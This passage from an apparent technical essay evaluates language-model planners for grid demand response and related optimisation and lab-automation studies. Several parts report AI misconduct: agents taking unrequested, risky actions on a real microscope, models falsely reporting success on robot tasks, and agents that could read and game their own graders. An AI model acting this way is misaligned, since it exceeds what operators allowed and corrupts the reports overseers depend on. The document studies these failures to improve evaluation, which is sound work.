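| Physical leverage | 0.975 | 0.664 | 0.00020 | 0.0034 |
| Summed voltage shortfall (pu) | 0.0493 | 0.1322 | 0.0041 | 0.058 |
| Objective J | 1550 | 2467 | not reported | not reported |

Physical leverage measures how strongly the targeted customers can affect the voltage. It fell by about a third, while the voltage shortfall grew to 2.68 times its earlier level. J rose by 59%, making the sequential runs with the fault slightly worse than the worst of the four fault-free modes (2388).

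A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the fault had no effect. When researchers run many tests, some will produce small p-values by luck. Holm's method compensates by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. De Curtò and de Zarzà applied it to 17 tests across their study. The p-value for leverage was the smallest, so multiplying it by 17 raised it from 0.00020 to 0.0034. The p-value for the shortfall was the fourth smallest, and multiplying it by 14 raised it to 0.058, just above the customary threshold of 0.05.

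The leverage result is less informative than the shortfall result, despite its tiny p-value. The code picks customers with low leverage, so leverage has to fall, and the test mostly confirms that the fault was switched on. The shortfall is the physical harm, but the evidence for its size comes from only five simulated days. If its p-value comes from a paired t-test, like others in the study, the 95% interval for the increase is roughly 0.04 to 0.12 pu, which would put the shortfall at about 2 to 3.5 times its earlier level. There is little doubt that the shortfall grew, because the increase follows from how voltage behaves along a cable.

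### Why the location of a cut matters

For one segment of cable, from point i to point j, Qu, Li and Dahleh (2016), in *Real-time Decentralized and Robust Voltage Control in Distribution Networks*, write the linearised DistFlow relation as:

v_j = v_i − 2 × (r × P + x × Q)

Here v is the square of the voltage, and P and Q are the real and reactive power flowing through the segment. Real power does useful work, while reactive power flows back and forth between the supply and equipment such as motors. The cable's resistance r and reactance x determine how much P and Q each lower the voltage.

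A cut relieves every segment between the substation and the customer, so it helps a neighbour to the extent that the neighbour's supply passes through the same segments:

rise in v at i from a cut at j = 2 × (resistance of the shared route from the substation) × (size of the cut)

In this example, a branch has ten customers in a row, with one segment of cable before each. Every segment has a resistance of 0.022 pu in the simulation, and the unit of power is 1 MVA, so a cut of 50 kW is 0.05 pu. We assume that the cut changes only real power and that the far end of the branch is at 0.9344 pu, the lowest voltage in hour 17 of the uncontrolled day. The square of this voltage is 0.8731.

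If the customer nearest the substation cuts its load, the routes from the substation to that customer and to the far end share a single segment. The squared voltage at the far end rises by 2 × 0.022 × 0.05 = 0.0022, which brings the voltage to 0.9356 pu.

If the customer at the far end makes the same cut, the shared route includes all ten segments. The squared voltage there rises by 2 × 0.22 × 0.05 = 0.022, and the voltage reaches 0.9461 pu.

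The far end started 0.0156 pu below the floor. The near cut removes about 8% of that shortfall and the far cut about 75%, although both cuts are 50 kW. The far cut also raises the voltage of every other customer on the branch, with smaller increases closer to the substation. Averaged over the ten customers, it raises the squared voltage 5.5 times as much as the near cut. The feeder's import falls by exactly 50 kW in both cases.

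This relation leaves out the power that cables lose as heat, which Qu and colleagues justify by noting that the losses are typically much smaller than the flows. Location matters even without this simplification. Christakou, Le Boudec and colleagues (2012), in *Efficient Computation of Sensitivity Coefficients of Node Voltages and Line Currents*, use a fuller description of the network to calculate how voltage responds to power, and the response still grows with distance from the substation. They also explain that real power matters so much on local lines because of the lines' resistance. Engineers usually relate voltage to reactive power alone on networks where resistance is negligible next to reactance, but local lines have too much resistance for that.

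Demand response can use these differences. In *Voltage-Load Sensitivity Matrix Based Demand Response for Voltage Control*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2017) used a matrix of such sensitivities to deploy demand response in a simulated 123-node network with a lot of solar power, and the method met their voltage requirements. Any controller meant to protect voltage needs this kind of information or a rule that approximates it.

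### Where the rise in J comes from

J rose by 917 points in the fault experiment. De Curtò and de Zarzà don't break this figure down, but their averages and the weights in the formula give a rough estimate. The voltage shortfall grew by 0.0829 pu, which at a weight of 4000 adds about 332 points, or 36% of the rise.

The remaining 585 points must come from import over the cap and curtailment. The faulty code requested smaller reductions, so curtailment presumably fell, which on its own would lower J. If so, import over the cap must have grown by more than 585 kWh over the day.

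Import doesn't depend on where customers are, so swapping them can't directly explain those 585 points. The smaller requests probably explain most of them, though the substituted customers may also have had less load to give up or complied less often. Nearly two thirds of the damage to J therefore seems to come from asking customers for too little, which is a more ordinary fault than pursuing the wrong goal.

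The smaller requests must also have contributed to the voltage shortfall, so the 2.68-fold increase is not the effect of bad targeting alone. If leverage is proportional to the voltage gained per kilowatt, the change of location left about 68% of the original effect (0.664 ÷ 0.975) and the smaller requests left 60%, so the two changes did similar harm to the voltage. Runs with only the swapped customers and runs with only the smaller requests would separate the effects, but de Curtò and de Zarzà report only the combination.

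### Why mode agreement stays the same

The argument against relying on mode agreement has three premises:

1. Mode agreement depends only on which mode the planner declared and which mode ran.
2. The physical outcome also depends on which customers receive requests, how much the requests ask for, how people respond, and the physics of the line.
3. These other factors can change for the worse while the declared mode and the mode that ran both stay the same.

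It follows that the physical outcome can get worse with no change in mode agreement.

The premise about mode agreement is true by definition. The premise about the outcome follows from how the system works, since the mode is only one input to the policy, and the policy's requests affect the voltage only through customers and cables. One example is enough to show that the outcome can get worse within a mode, and the two 50 kW cuts provide it, because the same executor in the same mode could request either. The conclusion therefore doesn't depend on whether a corrected p-value falls below 0.05. The experiment adds an estimate of how large the loss can be over a whole simulated day.

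When the executor guarantees a score of 1.0, the score provides no evidence about the targets or the amounts. If 5% of all runs have a targeting fault, so do 5% of the runs that score 1.0.

### Objections to the experiment

De Curtò and de Zarzà acknowledge that code injected the fault and that they did not observe a language model failing in this way spontaneously. Their experiment therefore shows how each measure responds to a fault known to be present, but not how often a model would pick the wrong customers or how bad its choices would be.

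Tests with injected errors and tests with errors that models make on their own are both useful. Li and colleagues built one benchmark with 1,266 injected errors, to check whether a detector finds the right mistake, and another with 6,292 optimisation models written by language models. Prasad and colleagues' design falls between these, because they plant the shortcut but the agent decides whether to take it. A similar test on the feeder could give the planner an easier goal to pursue instead, such as getting as many customers as possible to agree, and record whether its choice of targets changes. There is already some sign that injection isn't necessary, since de Curtò and de Zarzà's planner also did worse than a fixed policy in the same sequential mode when it chose the settings itself.

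The design guaranteed a mode agreement of 1.0 because the scoring rule has no term for targets or amounts. No fault confined to those could lower the score, whether a bug, a dishonest aggregator or a language model caused it. The guarantee therefore supports the argument, although it can be raised as an objection. The experiment's findings are the changes in voltage and J.

The objection that a richer measure of agreement would catch the fault is partly right. Comparing the customers the planner declared with those who received requests reveals the fault, since their overlap fell to 0.804 when the fault was present at every decision. Adding the requested amounts to the comparison should reveal the 60% scaling too. An engineer who can easily record this data should do so.

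Comparing a declared plan with its execution can't detect a mistake in the plan. Suppose the planner declares that customers near the substation should cut 50 kW each, and the executor sends them those requests. The mode, targets and amounts all agree, but the voltage at the far end of the branch is still too low. Li and colleagues ask separately whether an optimisation model's mathematics faithfully represents the stated problem and whether its code faithfully implements the mathematics. Measures of agreement correspond to the second question. A planner that chooses the wrong customers makes its mistake earlier, when it translates the operator's problem into a plan.

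Even when a declared plan is correct and followed exactly, it doesn't determine how customers respond. Two evenings with identical requests can end at different voltages if customers at the far end ignore the request on one of them.

Measuring the outcome can also miss the loss of the objective. On a mild day, when the voltage stays well above 0.95 pu, requests to the wrong customers cause no voltage shortfall, and J may hardly change. Li and colleagues describe the same problem in their field, where a model can produce the correct answer for one instance while leaving out a constraint that doesn't affect that answer. A physical test for objective substitution therefore has to include days on which the choice of customers affects the outcome.

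## Losses of this kind that were not injected

In the fault experiment, the experimenters programmed code to choose the wrong customers at a set rate. The same study also contains a loss that was not injected. De Curtò and de Zarzà let the planner fill in the whole typed policy on five simulated days. It declared sequential mode each day and the sequential executor ran each time, so mode agreement was perfect. Yet J averaged 2012, compared with 1550 when the experimenters fixed the settings and ran the same executor on the same days.

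### The planner's own settings

The difference is 462 points, about half of the 917 points that the injected fault added when it occurred at every planning decision. The p-value is 0.0019, or 0.031 after Holm's correction. If the uncorrected p-value comes from a paired t-test, the 95% interval for the difference is roughly 290 to 640 points. Five days are therefore enough to show that the planner's settings were worse for this feeder, but not to estimate precisely how much worse.

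Because the mode was the same, the loss must come from the other fields the planner filled in, such as whom to target, how much to ask for and the theme of the message. In the runs with fixed settings, the experimenters matched the intensity of the requests to the stress on the feeder. They didn't vary the planner's fields one at a time, so it isn't clear which field caused most of the loss.

One clue to the loss is that customers delivered 48.6% of the requested power under the planner's settings, compared with 54.2% under the fixed ones. The planner may have picked less willing customers or a less persuasive theme, or asked the same people too often. Requesting too much power is unlikely to explain the loss on its own, because the penalty in J is only a quarter of a point per kilowatt-hour curtailed. At that rate, 462 points would take 1,848 kWh of needless cuts in a day.

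Comparing the declared targets with the customers who received requests reveals the injected fault, but it would not have revealed this loss. The code contacted exactly the customers the policy called for, so the overlap was 1.00 under both the planner's settings and the fixed ones.

None of this shows that the planner was pursuing a different goal, since it could have been pursuing the assigned goal inefficiently. To call the loss objective substitution, one would need to name another goal that the planner's settings served better than the fixed settings did. Keeping customers happy is an unlikely candidate, because a planner that made easy requests for that reason would probably have received a larger share of what it asked for, not a smaller one.

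A simpler explanation is that the planner lacked information. It chose its settings from a short summary of the feeder that did not list the customers or give separate voltages for the four branches. If that was the cause, better information or a well-tested default should help, but a planner with a different goal could use the better information to pursue that goal.

### Solvers that answer a different question

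It is easier to tell whether the goal has changed when someone has written it down, as when a language model prepares an optimisation problem for a solver. The language model turns a description in words into a mathematical model and the code for it. The mathematical model states which quantities to choose, the constraints on them, and what to minimise or maximise. The solver is the executor, and it finds the best solution to whatever problem it receives.

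Li and colleagues list 83 types of mistake: 18 in the objective, 18 in the variables, 31 in the constraints and 16 in the code. They group objective substitution with three other mistakes the language model can make about what the user wants: minimising where it should maximise, turning a preference into a strict rule, and turning a strict rule into a preference. In one of their examples of the last mistake, a chemical tank must never fall below a safety level, but the mathematical model only adds a penalty when it does. If the penalty is small enough, the optimal plan lets the tank fall below that level.

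Li and colleagues gave the same 484 problems to 13 language models to see which mistakes occur without injection. Specialists checked all 6,292 results against validated references and found errors in 2,084, or 33%. Mistakes in the variables were the most common, with 1,126 cases. Only 92 results had a mistake in the objective, and 35 of those came from one model, ORLM-LLaMA-3-8B.

The specialists labelled these results only by broad family, so the exact number of objective substitutions is unknown, but it is at most 92, or 1.5% of the results. On these problems, language models seldom wrote down the wrong goal, and much more often had the right goal but described the available choices incorrectly.

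Benchmarks in this field usually check only whether the solver's optimal value matches the reference. This check passed 4,788 results, but 580 of them (12%) still contained an error. The share ranged from 1.0% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 31.1% for ORLM-LLaMA-3-8B. SIRL-Qwen2.5-7B, which its developers trained with feedback from a solver, had the most matching values of all 13 models but ranked seventh for fully correct results.

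These rates are probably too high for the best current models on similar problems. Li and colleagues left out GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro because those models would have made too few errors to study. They note that such models can still fail on harder problems, which are also much more expensive for specialists to check.

### A wrong model with the right answer

An error can go unnoticed when the value is correct, as in this small example. A clinic has three backup generators. A supplies 60 kW for $30 a night, B supplies 50 kW for $35, and C supplies 90 kW for $70. Exactly two must run each night so that one is still working if the other fails. The task is to meet demand at the lowest cost, but the language model writes "at most two" instead of "exactly two".

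On Monday the clinic needs 100 kW. The correct choice is A and B, which together supply 110 kW for $65. The faulty model makes the same choice, because no single generator can supply 100 kW. Its optimal value is also $65, so it passes the benchmark.

On Tuesday the clinic needs only 55 kW. The correct choice is still to run both A and B for $65, but the faulty model now runs A alone for $30. If A fails, the clinic loses power. Judged only by cost, the faulty model's choice looks like a saving.

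This kind of test usually detects a substituted objective more easily, because the optimal value is measured in terms of the objective. In the earlier two-van example, minimising the longest route gives 6 hours and minimising the total gives 10, so anyone who knows the answer should be 6 will see the mismatch. But an operator with a new problem doesn't know the answer in advance.

### Programs that run but are wrong

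Without a reference value, a user may know little more than that the code ran and the solver found a solution, which can be very weak evidence that the answer is correct. In *ReLoop*, Lian, Sun and colleagues (2026) wrote 190 retail problems about how much stock to order and when, with interacting limits on storage, shelf life and delivery times. They tested language models on these problems and on MAMO-ComplexLP, an existing set of 203 shorter problems.

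| Benchmark | Language model | Ran and found a solution | Correct optimal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail problems | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 0.5% |
| Retail problems | Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.1% | 22.6% |
| MAMO-ComplexLP | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.6% | 60.1% |
| MAMO-ComplexLP | Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.1% | 70.4% |

The 0.5% is one problem out of 190, and those 190 are 38 problems with five sets of numbers each. On most of the retail problems, a value had to be within 0.01% of the reference to count as correct, but this strictness explains little of the gap of 90 percentage points, since a tolerance of 1% raises DeepSeek's score only to 3.7%. The difficulty of the problems explains much more, because Lian and colleagues designed them to combine constraints in ways that language models handle badly. On the shorter problems, the gap was still 24 to 34 points.

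Automatic repair can make such errors harder to notice because it removes crashes that would show a program is broken. The full ReLoop procedure guides the language model through the formulation in stages and returns the solver's error messages to it. With this procedure, all of Claude's retail programs ran, but only 31.1% were correct. The share that ran but gave a wrong answer rose from about half to more than two thirds.

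ReLoop also checks programs for missing parts by changing one number drastically and solving the problem again. If cutting a warehouse's capacity to a thousandth of its original value barely affects the optimal value, the program has probably left out the capacity limit. This test raised Claude's accuracy on MAMO-ComplexLP from 75.4% to 79.8%.

However, the test is poorly suited to objective substitution, because the wrong objective often depends on the same data as the right one. If travel times are cut to a thousandth of their original values, both the longest route and the total travel time get shorter. *ORSMT* (2026), which uses automated logical proof to look for discrepancies in such programs, reports 203 outputs with a disagreement about which decisions are better. ReLoop gave a verdict on 202 of them and passed 200.

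Results from October 2026 suggest that the problem persists. In *Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested a method that writes the mathematics and then the code, without worked examples. It got the right answer on 44.8% of problems across six benchmarks, ranging from 11.8% to 73.6% on individual benchmarks. In one of their examples, the task requires 5B ≥ 2A, but both the mathematics and the code have 5B ≤ 2A, so comparing the two would show perfect agreement despite the error.

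### When the checker makes the same mistake

A natural remedy is to have a language model check the result against the original description. *VERISIMPL* (Abdul Rahman, Andrade Cuellar and colleagues, 2026) makes this easier by breaking the check into small questions. In some, the solver fills in most of the values in a solution, and the language model works out a missing one from the description. In others, the language model judges whether a particular set of values is allowed. If all its answers match the program's, the program counts as fully verified.

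Passing every check is useful evidence that an answer is correct. Averaged across four benchmarks, 91.5% of GPT-4o's fully verified answers were correct, compared with 65.5% of all its answers. For DeepSeek's R1, the figures were 78.5% and 72.8%, a much smaller improvement. But these averages give every benchmark equal weight, and on one benchmark only three of R1's answers seem to have passed every check. On the largest benchmark, 95.7% of R1's fully verified answers were correct.

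Some wrong answers still pass because the program and the checker reflect the same misreading of the description. In one case, a pet-food company wants to maximise its profit from two products. The program subtracted the cost of mixing and packaging but not the cost of the ingredients. Its solution was to make 50,000 packs of one product and 100,000 of the other. The program's formula gives a profit of $307,500, which leaves out the cost of 400,000 pounds of grain and 300,000 pounds of meat.

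In one run, the language model included the cost of the ingredients when it calculated the profit from the description, which exposed the error. In another run, it left out that cost, as the program had, and the program passed. Li and colleagues would classify this as an omitted term in the objective, not as objective substitution, but the effect is similar because the solver maximises something other than profit.

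Abdul Rahman and colleagues' other example of a shared misreading is less convincing. In a roster problem for bus drivers who work eight-hour shifts, the program's answer of 150 drivers is the correct minimum, although the paper counts it as wrong. Three of the day's six periods need 70, 50 and 30 drivers, and no shift covers more than one of those three, so at least 150 drivers are needed. The program may have represented the shifts incorrectly, as the paper says, but its answer isn't evidence of that.

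The pet-food case shows why a second opinion may add less than it seems to. If the checker misses the same problems as the planner, its agreement partly repeats the planner's judgement. On a feeder, a language model that always rates high-load customers as the best targets could choose them as planner and then approve the choice as checker. A voltage calculation based on what customers actually did doesn't depend on that rating.

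### Unrequested actions on a real microscope

In *Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy*, Mandal, Soni and colleagues (2025) tested language-model agents on a real instrument that can break, unlike the simulated feeder and the optimisation problems, which involve no such equipment. The instrument, an atomic force microscope, maps a surface with a very fine tip on a tiny flexible beam called a cantilever. Four language models each attempted 100 tasks three times, writing code that controlled the microscope and analysed its images.

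GPT-4o, the most successful of the four, made errors in 29% of its 300 trials. Most were coding mistakes, but in 17 trials (5.7%) the agent failed to follow its instructions. In one, it was told only to change the cantilever but also moved the tip, which the researchers describe as potentially risky. In another, it was asked to take an image and calculate the friction but also did things nobody had requested. Mandal and colleagues call this behaviour "sleepwalking" and also observed it in the other language models.

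Sleepwalking differs from objective substitution because the agent may do what the user wanted and then go further. The final result was sometimes correct, so a measure of task success could miss the problem. A measure of instruction-following is more informative here, because checking each action against the request would catch the extra actions.

The 5.7% includes every kind of failure to follow instructions, so the rate of risky movements can't be higher than that and may be much lower. The 300 trials provide less evidence than 300 independent trials would, because they repeat the same 100 tasks with settings meant to keep the output consistent. The agents also had no documentation for the most delicate operations, such as laser alignment, which limited the harm they were likely to do.

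All four language models date from 2024, so these figures are a poor guide to current models. They are more relevant to the feeder experiments, which used one of the four, Llama-3.3-70B, as the planner. That model made errors in 60.6% of its trials on the microscope.

### How often this happens on real equipment

Nobody injected the losses described here, so a planner can produce a bad result while the usual checks pass, even without a dishonest aggregator or a deliberate bug. These studies can't show how often this happens in a working plant or on a live power line. The feeder study measures a physical outcome, but only in simulation and without showing that the goal changed. In the optimisation studies, specialists can identify a wrong goal, but no equipment acts on it. The microscope study used a real microscope, but the researchers counted errors rather than damage.

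The error rates also depend heavily on the choice of problems and language models. Lian and colleagues picked hard problems, which increases the number of failures. Li and colleagues excluded the strongest language models, which solve the study's problems easily. An average of these rates would not describe any actual deployment. Working systems may have safeguards that the benchmarks lack, such as the software replica on which NASA's engineers tested the rover's commands.

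Even a reliable error rate per program would not give the rate of physical losses, because a company may write an optimisation program once and run it every day for years. The clinic's faulty program chooses correctly whenever demand is above 60 kW, because A alone is then too small and C alone costs more than A and B together. If demand is 60 kW or less on one night in ten, this one mistake leaves the clinic without a backup about 36 times a year. If demand never falls that low, the mistake has no effect and may never be noticed.

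## Measures that lie between the plan and the outcome

When J gets worse, the score alone doesn't show whether the code contacted the wrong customers or requested the wrong amounts, or whether the customers refused. De Curtò and de Zarzà therefore define five measures for the steps between the declared mode and the final score: faithfulness, groundedness, minimality, coherence and realisation.

A planner that quietly requests too little is a hard test for all five measures. The fault that de Curtò and de Zarzà injected cut requests to 60% of their proper size but also swapped the customers, and they didn't test the smaller requests alone. The effect of small requests on each measure is therefore derived here from the definitions, not from an experiment.

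Suppose the feeder is 100 kW over its import cap for an hour. The executor picks ten customers who can each cut 25 kW and requests 20 kW from each. Five comply, so the load falls by 100 kW, to the cap. With the fault, the same ten customers each receive a request for 12 kW. The same five comply, so the load falls by 60 kW and the feeder stays 40 kW over its cap.

### Faithfulness

Faithfulness is the overlap between the customers the plan called for and the customers who received a directive:

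faithfulness = customers on both lists ÷ customers on at least one list

If the plan calls for ten customers and the directives go to eight of them and two others, eight customers are on both lists and twelve are on at least one. Faithfulness is then 8 ÷ 12, or 0.67.

The formula contains no amounts. In the example hour, the same ten customers receive requests with and without the fault, so faithfulness is 1.0 both times.

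### Groundedness

Groundedness is the share of requests that customers could physically meet, with a margin of 5%:

groundedness = requests within 105% of the load that can really be cut ÷ all requests

A customer who can cut 25 kW may receive a request for up to 26.25 kW. Requests for 20 kW and 12 kW both pass, so groundedness is also 1.0 with or without the fault.

Smaller requests can raise the groundedness score because it sets a maximum for each request but no minimum. Say five customers can each cut 10 kW and receive requests for 8, 9, 10, 12 and 15 kW. The last two are too large, so groundedness is 0.6. If a fault reduces every request to 60% of its original size, the largest is 9 kW and groundedness rises to 1.0, although the total request has dropped from 54 kW to 32.4 kW.

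### Minimality and coherence

Minimality concerns whether a plan cuts more than it needs to, and it counts only the hours in which the dispatch succeeded. A simple version is:

minimality = average of (cut needed ÷ cut delivered) over the successful hours

With full requests, the example hour scores 100 ÷ 100, or 1.0. With the fault, the hour fails and drops out of the average.

Leaving out failed hours prevents a planner from scoring well on minimality by doing almost nothing, but it can also reward requests that are too small. Suppose three hours need cuts of 50, 100 and 100 kW, and full requests deliver 100, 125 and 125 kW. The ratios of needed to delivered cuts are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.8, which average 0.70. If the planner requests only 60% as much, customers deliver 60, 75 and 75 kW. Minimality rises to 0.83, the ratio for the first hour, because the feeder exceeds its cap in the other two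 hours and they are left out.

Coherence concerns whether the parts of a plan fit together. One simple way to score it is:

coherence = directives that contradict no other part of the plan ÷ all directives

If two of ten directives go to customers whom the same plan exempts for that hour, coherence is 0.8. Reducing every request by the same proportion creates no such contradictions. A stricter version could check whether the requests add up to the total the planner declared. That would detect code that shrinks the requests afterwards, but not a planner that declares too small a total.

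De Curtò and de Zarzà report no values for minimality or coherence, so there is no evidence yet that either measure distinguishes good runs from bad ones on the feeder.

### Realisation

Realisation measures how much of the requested reduction customers deliver:

realisation = power delivered ÷ power requested

In the example hour, this ratio is 0.5 both with full requests (100 ÷ 200) and with the fault (60 ÷ 120), because the fault reduces both numbers by the same proportion. If people agree more readily to small requests, the faulty planner would score higher.

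On the simulated feeder, realisation was almost the same in all four forced modes, but J varied widely. Search had the lowest realisation (0.533) and the best J (1277), while hierarchical mode had the highest realisation (0.548) and the worst J (2388). The difference of 1.5 percentage points is too small to suggest that high realisation is harmful. It is also too small for customers' response rates to explain why one mode did so much better than another.

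Real programmes have a similar problem. *Demand response issues and performance 2024* (2025), by California ISO, which operates most of the state's power grid, covers 20 high-load days in summer 2024. One group of utility-run programmes reported cutting 91% of the load the market had scheduled them to cut, but the utilities had offered the market only 44% of the capacity credited to these programmes. If the market had called on all the offered capacity and the programmes had performed at the same rate, the reduction would have been about 40% of the credited capacity.

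Outside companies offered nearly all their credited capacity but reported delivering only 54% of their scheduled reductions, so they look much worse on realisation and somewhat better on the share of promised capacity they would deliver. All these figures are based on the providers' own data, including estimates of how much electricity customers would have used without the request.

The 54% also depends on how one adds up the deliveries. California ISO counted each resource only up to its schedule, and without that cap the figure was 113%. Suppose two resources are each scheduled for 10 MW, and one delivers 20 MW and the other 3 MW. Together they deliver 115% of the schedule, or 65% with the cap. The cap matters on a feeder too, because extra cuts near the substation do little for the voltage at the far end of a branch.

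### Similar faithfulness, very different results

Unlike the smaller requests, the swapped customers do lower faithfulness. But a low score can also come from a planner that is working well:

| Run | Faithfulness | J (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Search, no fault | 0.79 | 1277 |
| Sequential, no fault | 1.00 | 1550 |
| Sequential, fault at every decision | 0.804 | 2467 |

The search run and the faulty sequential run have nearly the same faithfulness, but J is almost twice as high in the faulty run. The 95% interval for the faulty run's faithfulness is 0.722 to 0.885, which includes 0.79. Ranking the three runs by faithfulness would put the best run last.

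The final list of targets can differ from the planner's declared list for a good reason, because search compares targets and may find a better set. If the planner names high-load customers but a schedule with more customers at the far end of a branch has a lower predicted cost, the executor issues that schedule.

Faithfulness was still 0.804 when the fault occurred at every decision. One likely reason is that both lists come from the same 40 customers. If each list has 30 names, they must share at least 20, so faithfulness can't fall below 20 ÷ 40, or 0.5.

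Faithfulness is more useful when an engineer compares a run with earlier runs of the same executor. A score of 0.80 is normal for search but a warning sign in sequential mode, which scores 1.00 when it works properly. For search, it would also help to compare the directives with the schedule the executor selected, rather than with the planner's first list. A search run without faults should then score 1.00, and a fault that swaps customers after the selection would lower the score.

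Plan adherence needs the same caution. In the household tasks of Oota and colleagues, all three models solved more tasks in hierarchical mode than in sequential mode, even though they completed a smaller share of their planned steps.

### When the forecast is wrong

Groundedness depends on forecasts because the executor doesn't know in advance how much load each customer will have. In an experiment called E3, de Curtò and de Zarzà added random errors to the forecasts and recorded the effect on groundedness and J. The noise level σ sets the typical size of the errors, and the slopes give the change for an increase of 1 in σ:

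| Mode | Slope of groundedness | Slope of J |
|---|---|---|
| Predefined | −0.404 | +821 |
| Sequential | −0.404 | +926 |
| Hierarchical | −0.660 | +225 |
| Search | −0.709 | +1380 |

An increase of 0.1 in σ lowers search's groundedness by about 0.07 and raises its J by about 138 points. For sequential mode, the same increase lowers groundedness by about 0.04 and raises J by about 93 points.

Search is the most sensitive on both measures, probably because it uses the forecast twice, first to build its candidates and then to choose among them. When the predictions contain random errors, the candidate predicted to perform best is often one whose errors happened to make it look better than it is. This becomes more likely as the number of candidates grows.

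Search could still be the best choice under moderate noise, because it starts with a large lead. If the slopes hold from the baseline scores onwards, search would stay ahead of sequential mode until σ reached about 0.6, and ahead of predefined mode until about 0.5. These estimates are rough because de Curtò and de Zarzà used at most five random seeds per experiment and the true curves may not be straight.

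Hierarchical mode lost groundedness much faster than predefined mode, but its J rose only about a quarter as much. One explanation is that hierarchical mode already had a poor J, so there was less good planning for bad forecasts to spoil. Another is that the only forecast errors that lower groundedness are overestimates of a customer's load, which may make the request too large. An underestimate may make the request too small, which leaves the feeder over its limits without lowering groundedness.

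De Curtò and de Zarzà also use code to label each simulated day by its main failure. The label for a mistaken picture of the feeder's state applied to 66.7% of days at σ = 0.10 and 91.7% at σ = 0.20. These shares would fit 8 and 11 days out of 12, the total from four modes with three seeds each, so they may rest on very few runs. At higher noise, another label can take priority, so this one's share may fall even though the forecasts have become worse. Someone who watched only this label could mistake the drop for an improvement.

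### Which customers respond

Realisation is a single figure for all customers. To see how compliance varied among them, de Curtò and de Zarzà broke down 2,831 directives by the customer's personality type in experiment E6. Idealists complied with 73.9% of their directives and opportunists with 47.7%, with the other types in between. On average, the messages raised idealists' willingness by 0.104 and lowered that of opportunists, the only type with a negative average, by 0.041.

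Such a breakdown can help explain a fall in compliance. At these rates, moving a quarter of all directives from idealists to opportunists would lower overall compliance by 6.6 percentage points, even if nobody became less willing. If compliance fell within every type, the messages or the frequency of requests would be more likely causes. Separately breaking down the runs in which the planner chose its own settings could show which explanation fits their lower realisation.

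Compliance and realisation can also differ, because compliance counts every directive equally. If four households agree to cut 5 kW each and a factory refuses to cut 50 kW, compliance is 80% but realisation is 20 ÷ 70, or 29%.

The difference between idealists and opportunists comes partly from how the simulation works. In the earlier microgrid simulation, on which the feeder study builds, de Curtò and de Zarzà gave idealists a bias towards cooperating and a resistance to messages of 0.15, and opportunists a bias against cooperating and a resistance of 0.45. That simulation produced the same order, with a final propensity to cooperate of 0.447 for idealists and 0.224 for opportunists.

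If the same resistances apply on the feeder, the messages raise idealists' probability of complying by about 0.09 and lower opportunists' by about 0.02. Together, these effects account for roughly two fifths of the difference in compliance, and the rest must come mainly from the coded base probability. The messages' share also depends on the design, because the prompt describes the customer's personality to the language model before the model estimates the effect.

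De Curtò and de Zarzà repeated that estimate with five language models. Four of them ranked idealists as the most persuadable and pragmatists second, and all five ranked pragmatists above opportunists. The order is therefore not specific to Llama, but real households might respond quite differently. E6 is best read as a check that the measure can recover known differences between groups.

It is harder to tell whether a customer's position on the feeder affects compliance. Cuts at the far end of a branch help the voltage most, so a sensible planner may contact customers there more often, and people comply less as they tire of repeated requests. Low compliance at the far end could therefore be due to the location or to the number of earlier requests. De Curtò and de Zarzà acknowledge this confound and draw no conclusion about position. A fairer test would send the same number of requests to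 customers at every position, even where a cut would do little good.

### Finding the source of a loss

These measures are most useful after J or the voltage has shown that a run went badly, because they can narrow down where the loss arose. In the fault experiment, the drop in faithfulness points to the choice of customers. When the planner chose its own settings, realisation fell but faithfulness did not, which points to customers' response to the plan.

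The measures are much weaker as an alarm. A planner that contacts the right customers but requests 60% of what is needed can score well on all five, so an operator who waited for one of them to drop might never look at the voltage. If the voltage is poor and the five scores are normal, the size of the requests is an obvious next thing to check:

sufficiency = power requested ÷ power that needs to be requested

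At hour 17, a planner must request about 1,000 kW to clear the excess of 544 kW. If it requests only 600 kW, its sufficiency is 0.6, which immediately shows that it requested too little.

This sixth measure has its own weakness, because the amount needed depends on a forecast of the load and an estimate of how many people will comply. If the forecast puts the excess at 300 kW when it is actually 544 kW, a request for about 560 kW looks sufficient, but the feeder still ends the hour more than 200 kW over its cap.

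## Measuring the physical outcome independently of the planner

The most direct way to judge a planner is to measure the physical result with as little help from the planner as possible. For example, a meter at the substation records how much electricity the feeder imports, regardless of the forecast.

### What independence requires

Suppose a builder installs a steel beam and an inspector has to decide whether it is strong enough. If the inspector asks the builder, she learns only what the builder thinks. If she redoes the calculation with the builder's measurements, she will catch arithmetic errors but not a mismeasured span. Even if she measures the span herself, she will repeat the builder's mistake if they both use the same faulty load table.

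An evaluator should not rely on the planner's report, data or model of the physics. The evaluator on the simulated feeder does not depend on the planner's report or forecasts, but it shares a power-flow model with the search executor.

The planner also shouldn't have access to the evaluator. In *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026), agents submit structured answers to engineering problems. Code recomputes the physics and lists any violated limits, and the agent's explanation doesn't affect the score. The agent works in a sandbox with no access to the evaluator, because an agent that can read files could otherwise grade its own answers, even if told not to.

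*SciHorizon-eLab* (2026) applies a similar separation when language models write the test. One agent writes a program that carries out a laboratory procedure in simulation, and another writes the conditions for success. The second agent can't see the program, so its conditions can't just describe whatever the program does. But both agents work from the same version of the procedure, so a mistake in it can affect both the program and the conditions.

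An evaluator also needs to know the initial state. *PhyAgentOS* (2026), which describes an operating system for robot agents, points out that a final image can't establish that a robot moved an object, since the object may have been there all along. On a feeder, an acceptable voltage at 6 p.m. could be due to customers cutting their electricity use or to a cool evening.

### Reported and actual success

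In *From Language to Action*, Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues (2026) had four language models control a simulated household robot. The robot first put a mug, a box and a cube away in a cupboard. It then had to swap the mug and the cube, which meant finding a temporary place for one of them. Each model reported at the end of each task whether it had succeeded, and the researchers compared these reports with the positions of the objects in the simulator.

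DeepSeek V3.1 reported success in all 306 attempts but swapped the objects in only 75.5% of them, so about 75 reports were false. GPT-4.1 succeeded in 44.4% of its attempts and Qwen3 Coder in 66.2%, and both reported success after some failures. Claude 4 Sonnet made no false reports of success, but it succeeded in all 16 of its attempts, so there were no failures to misreport.

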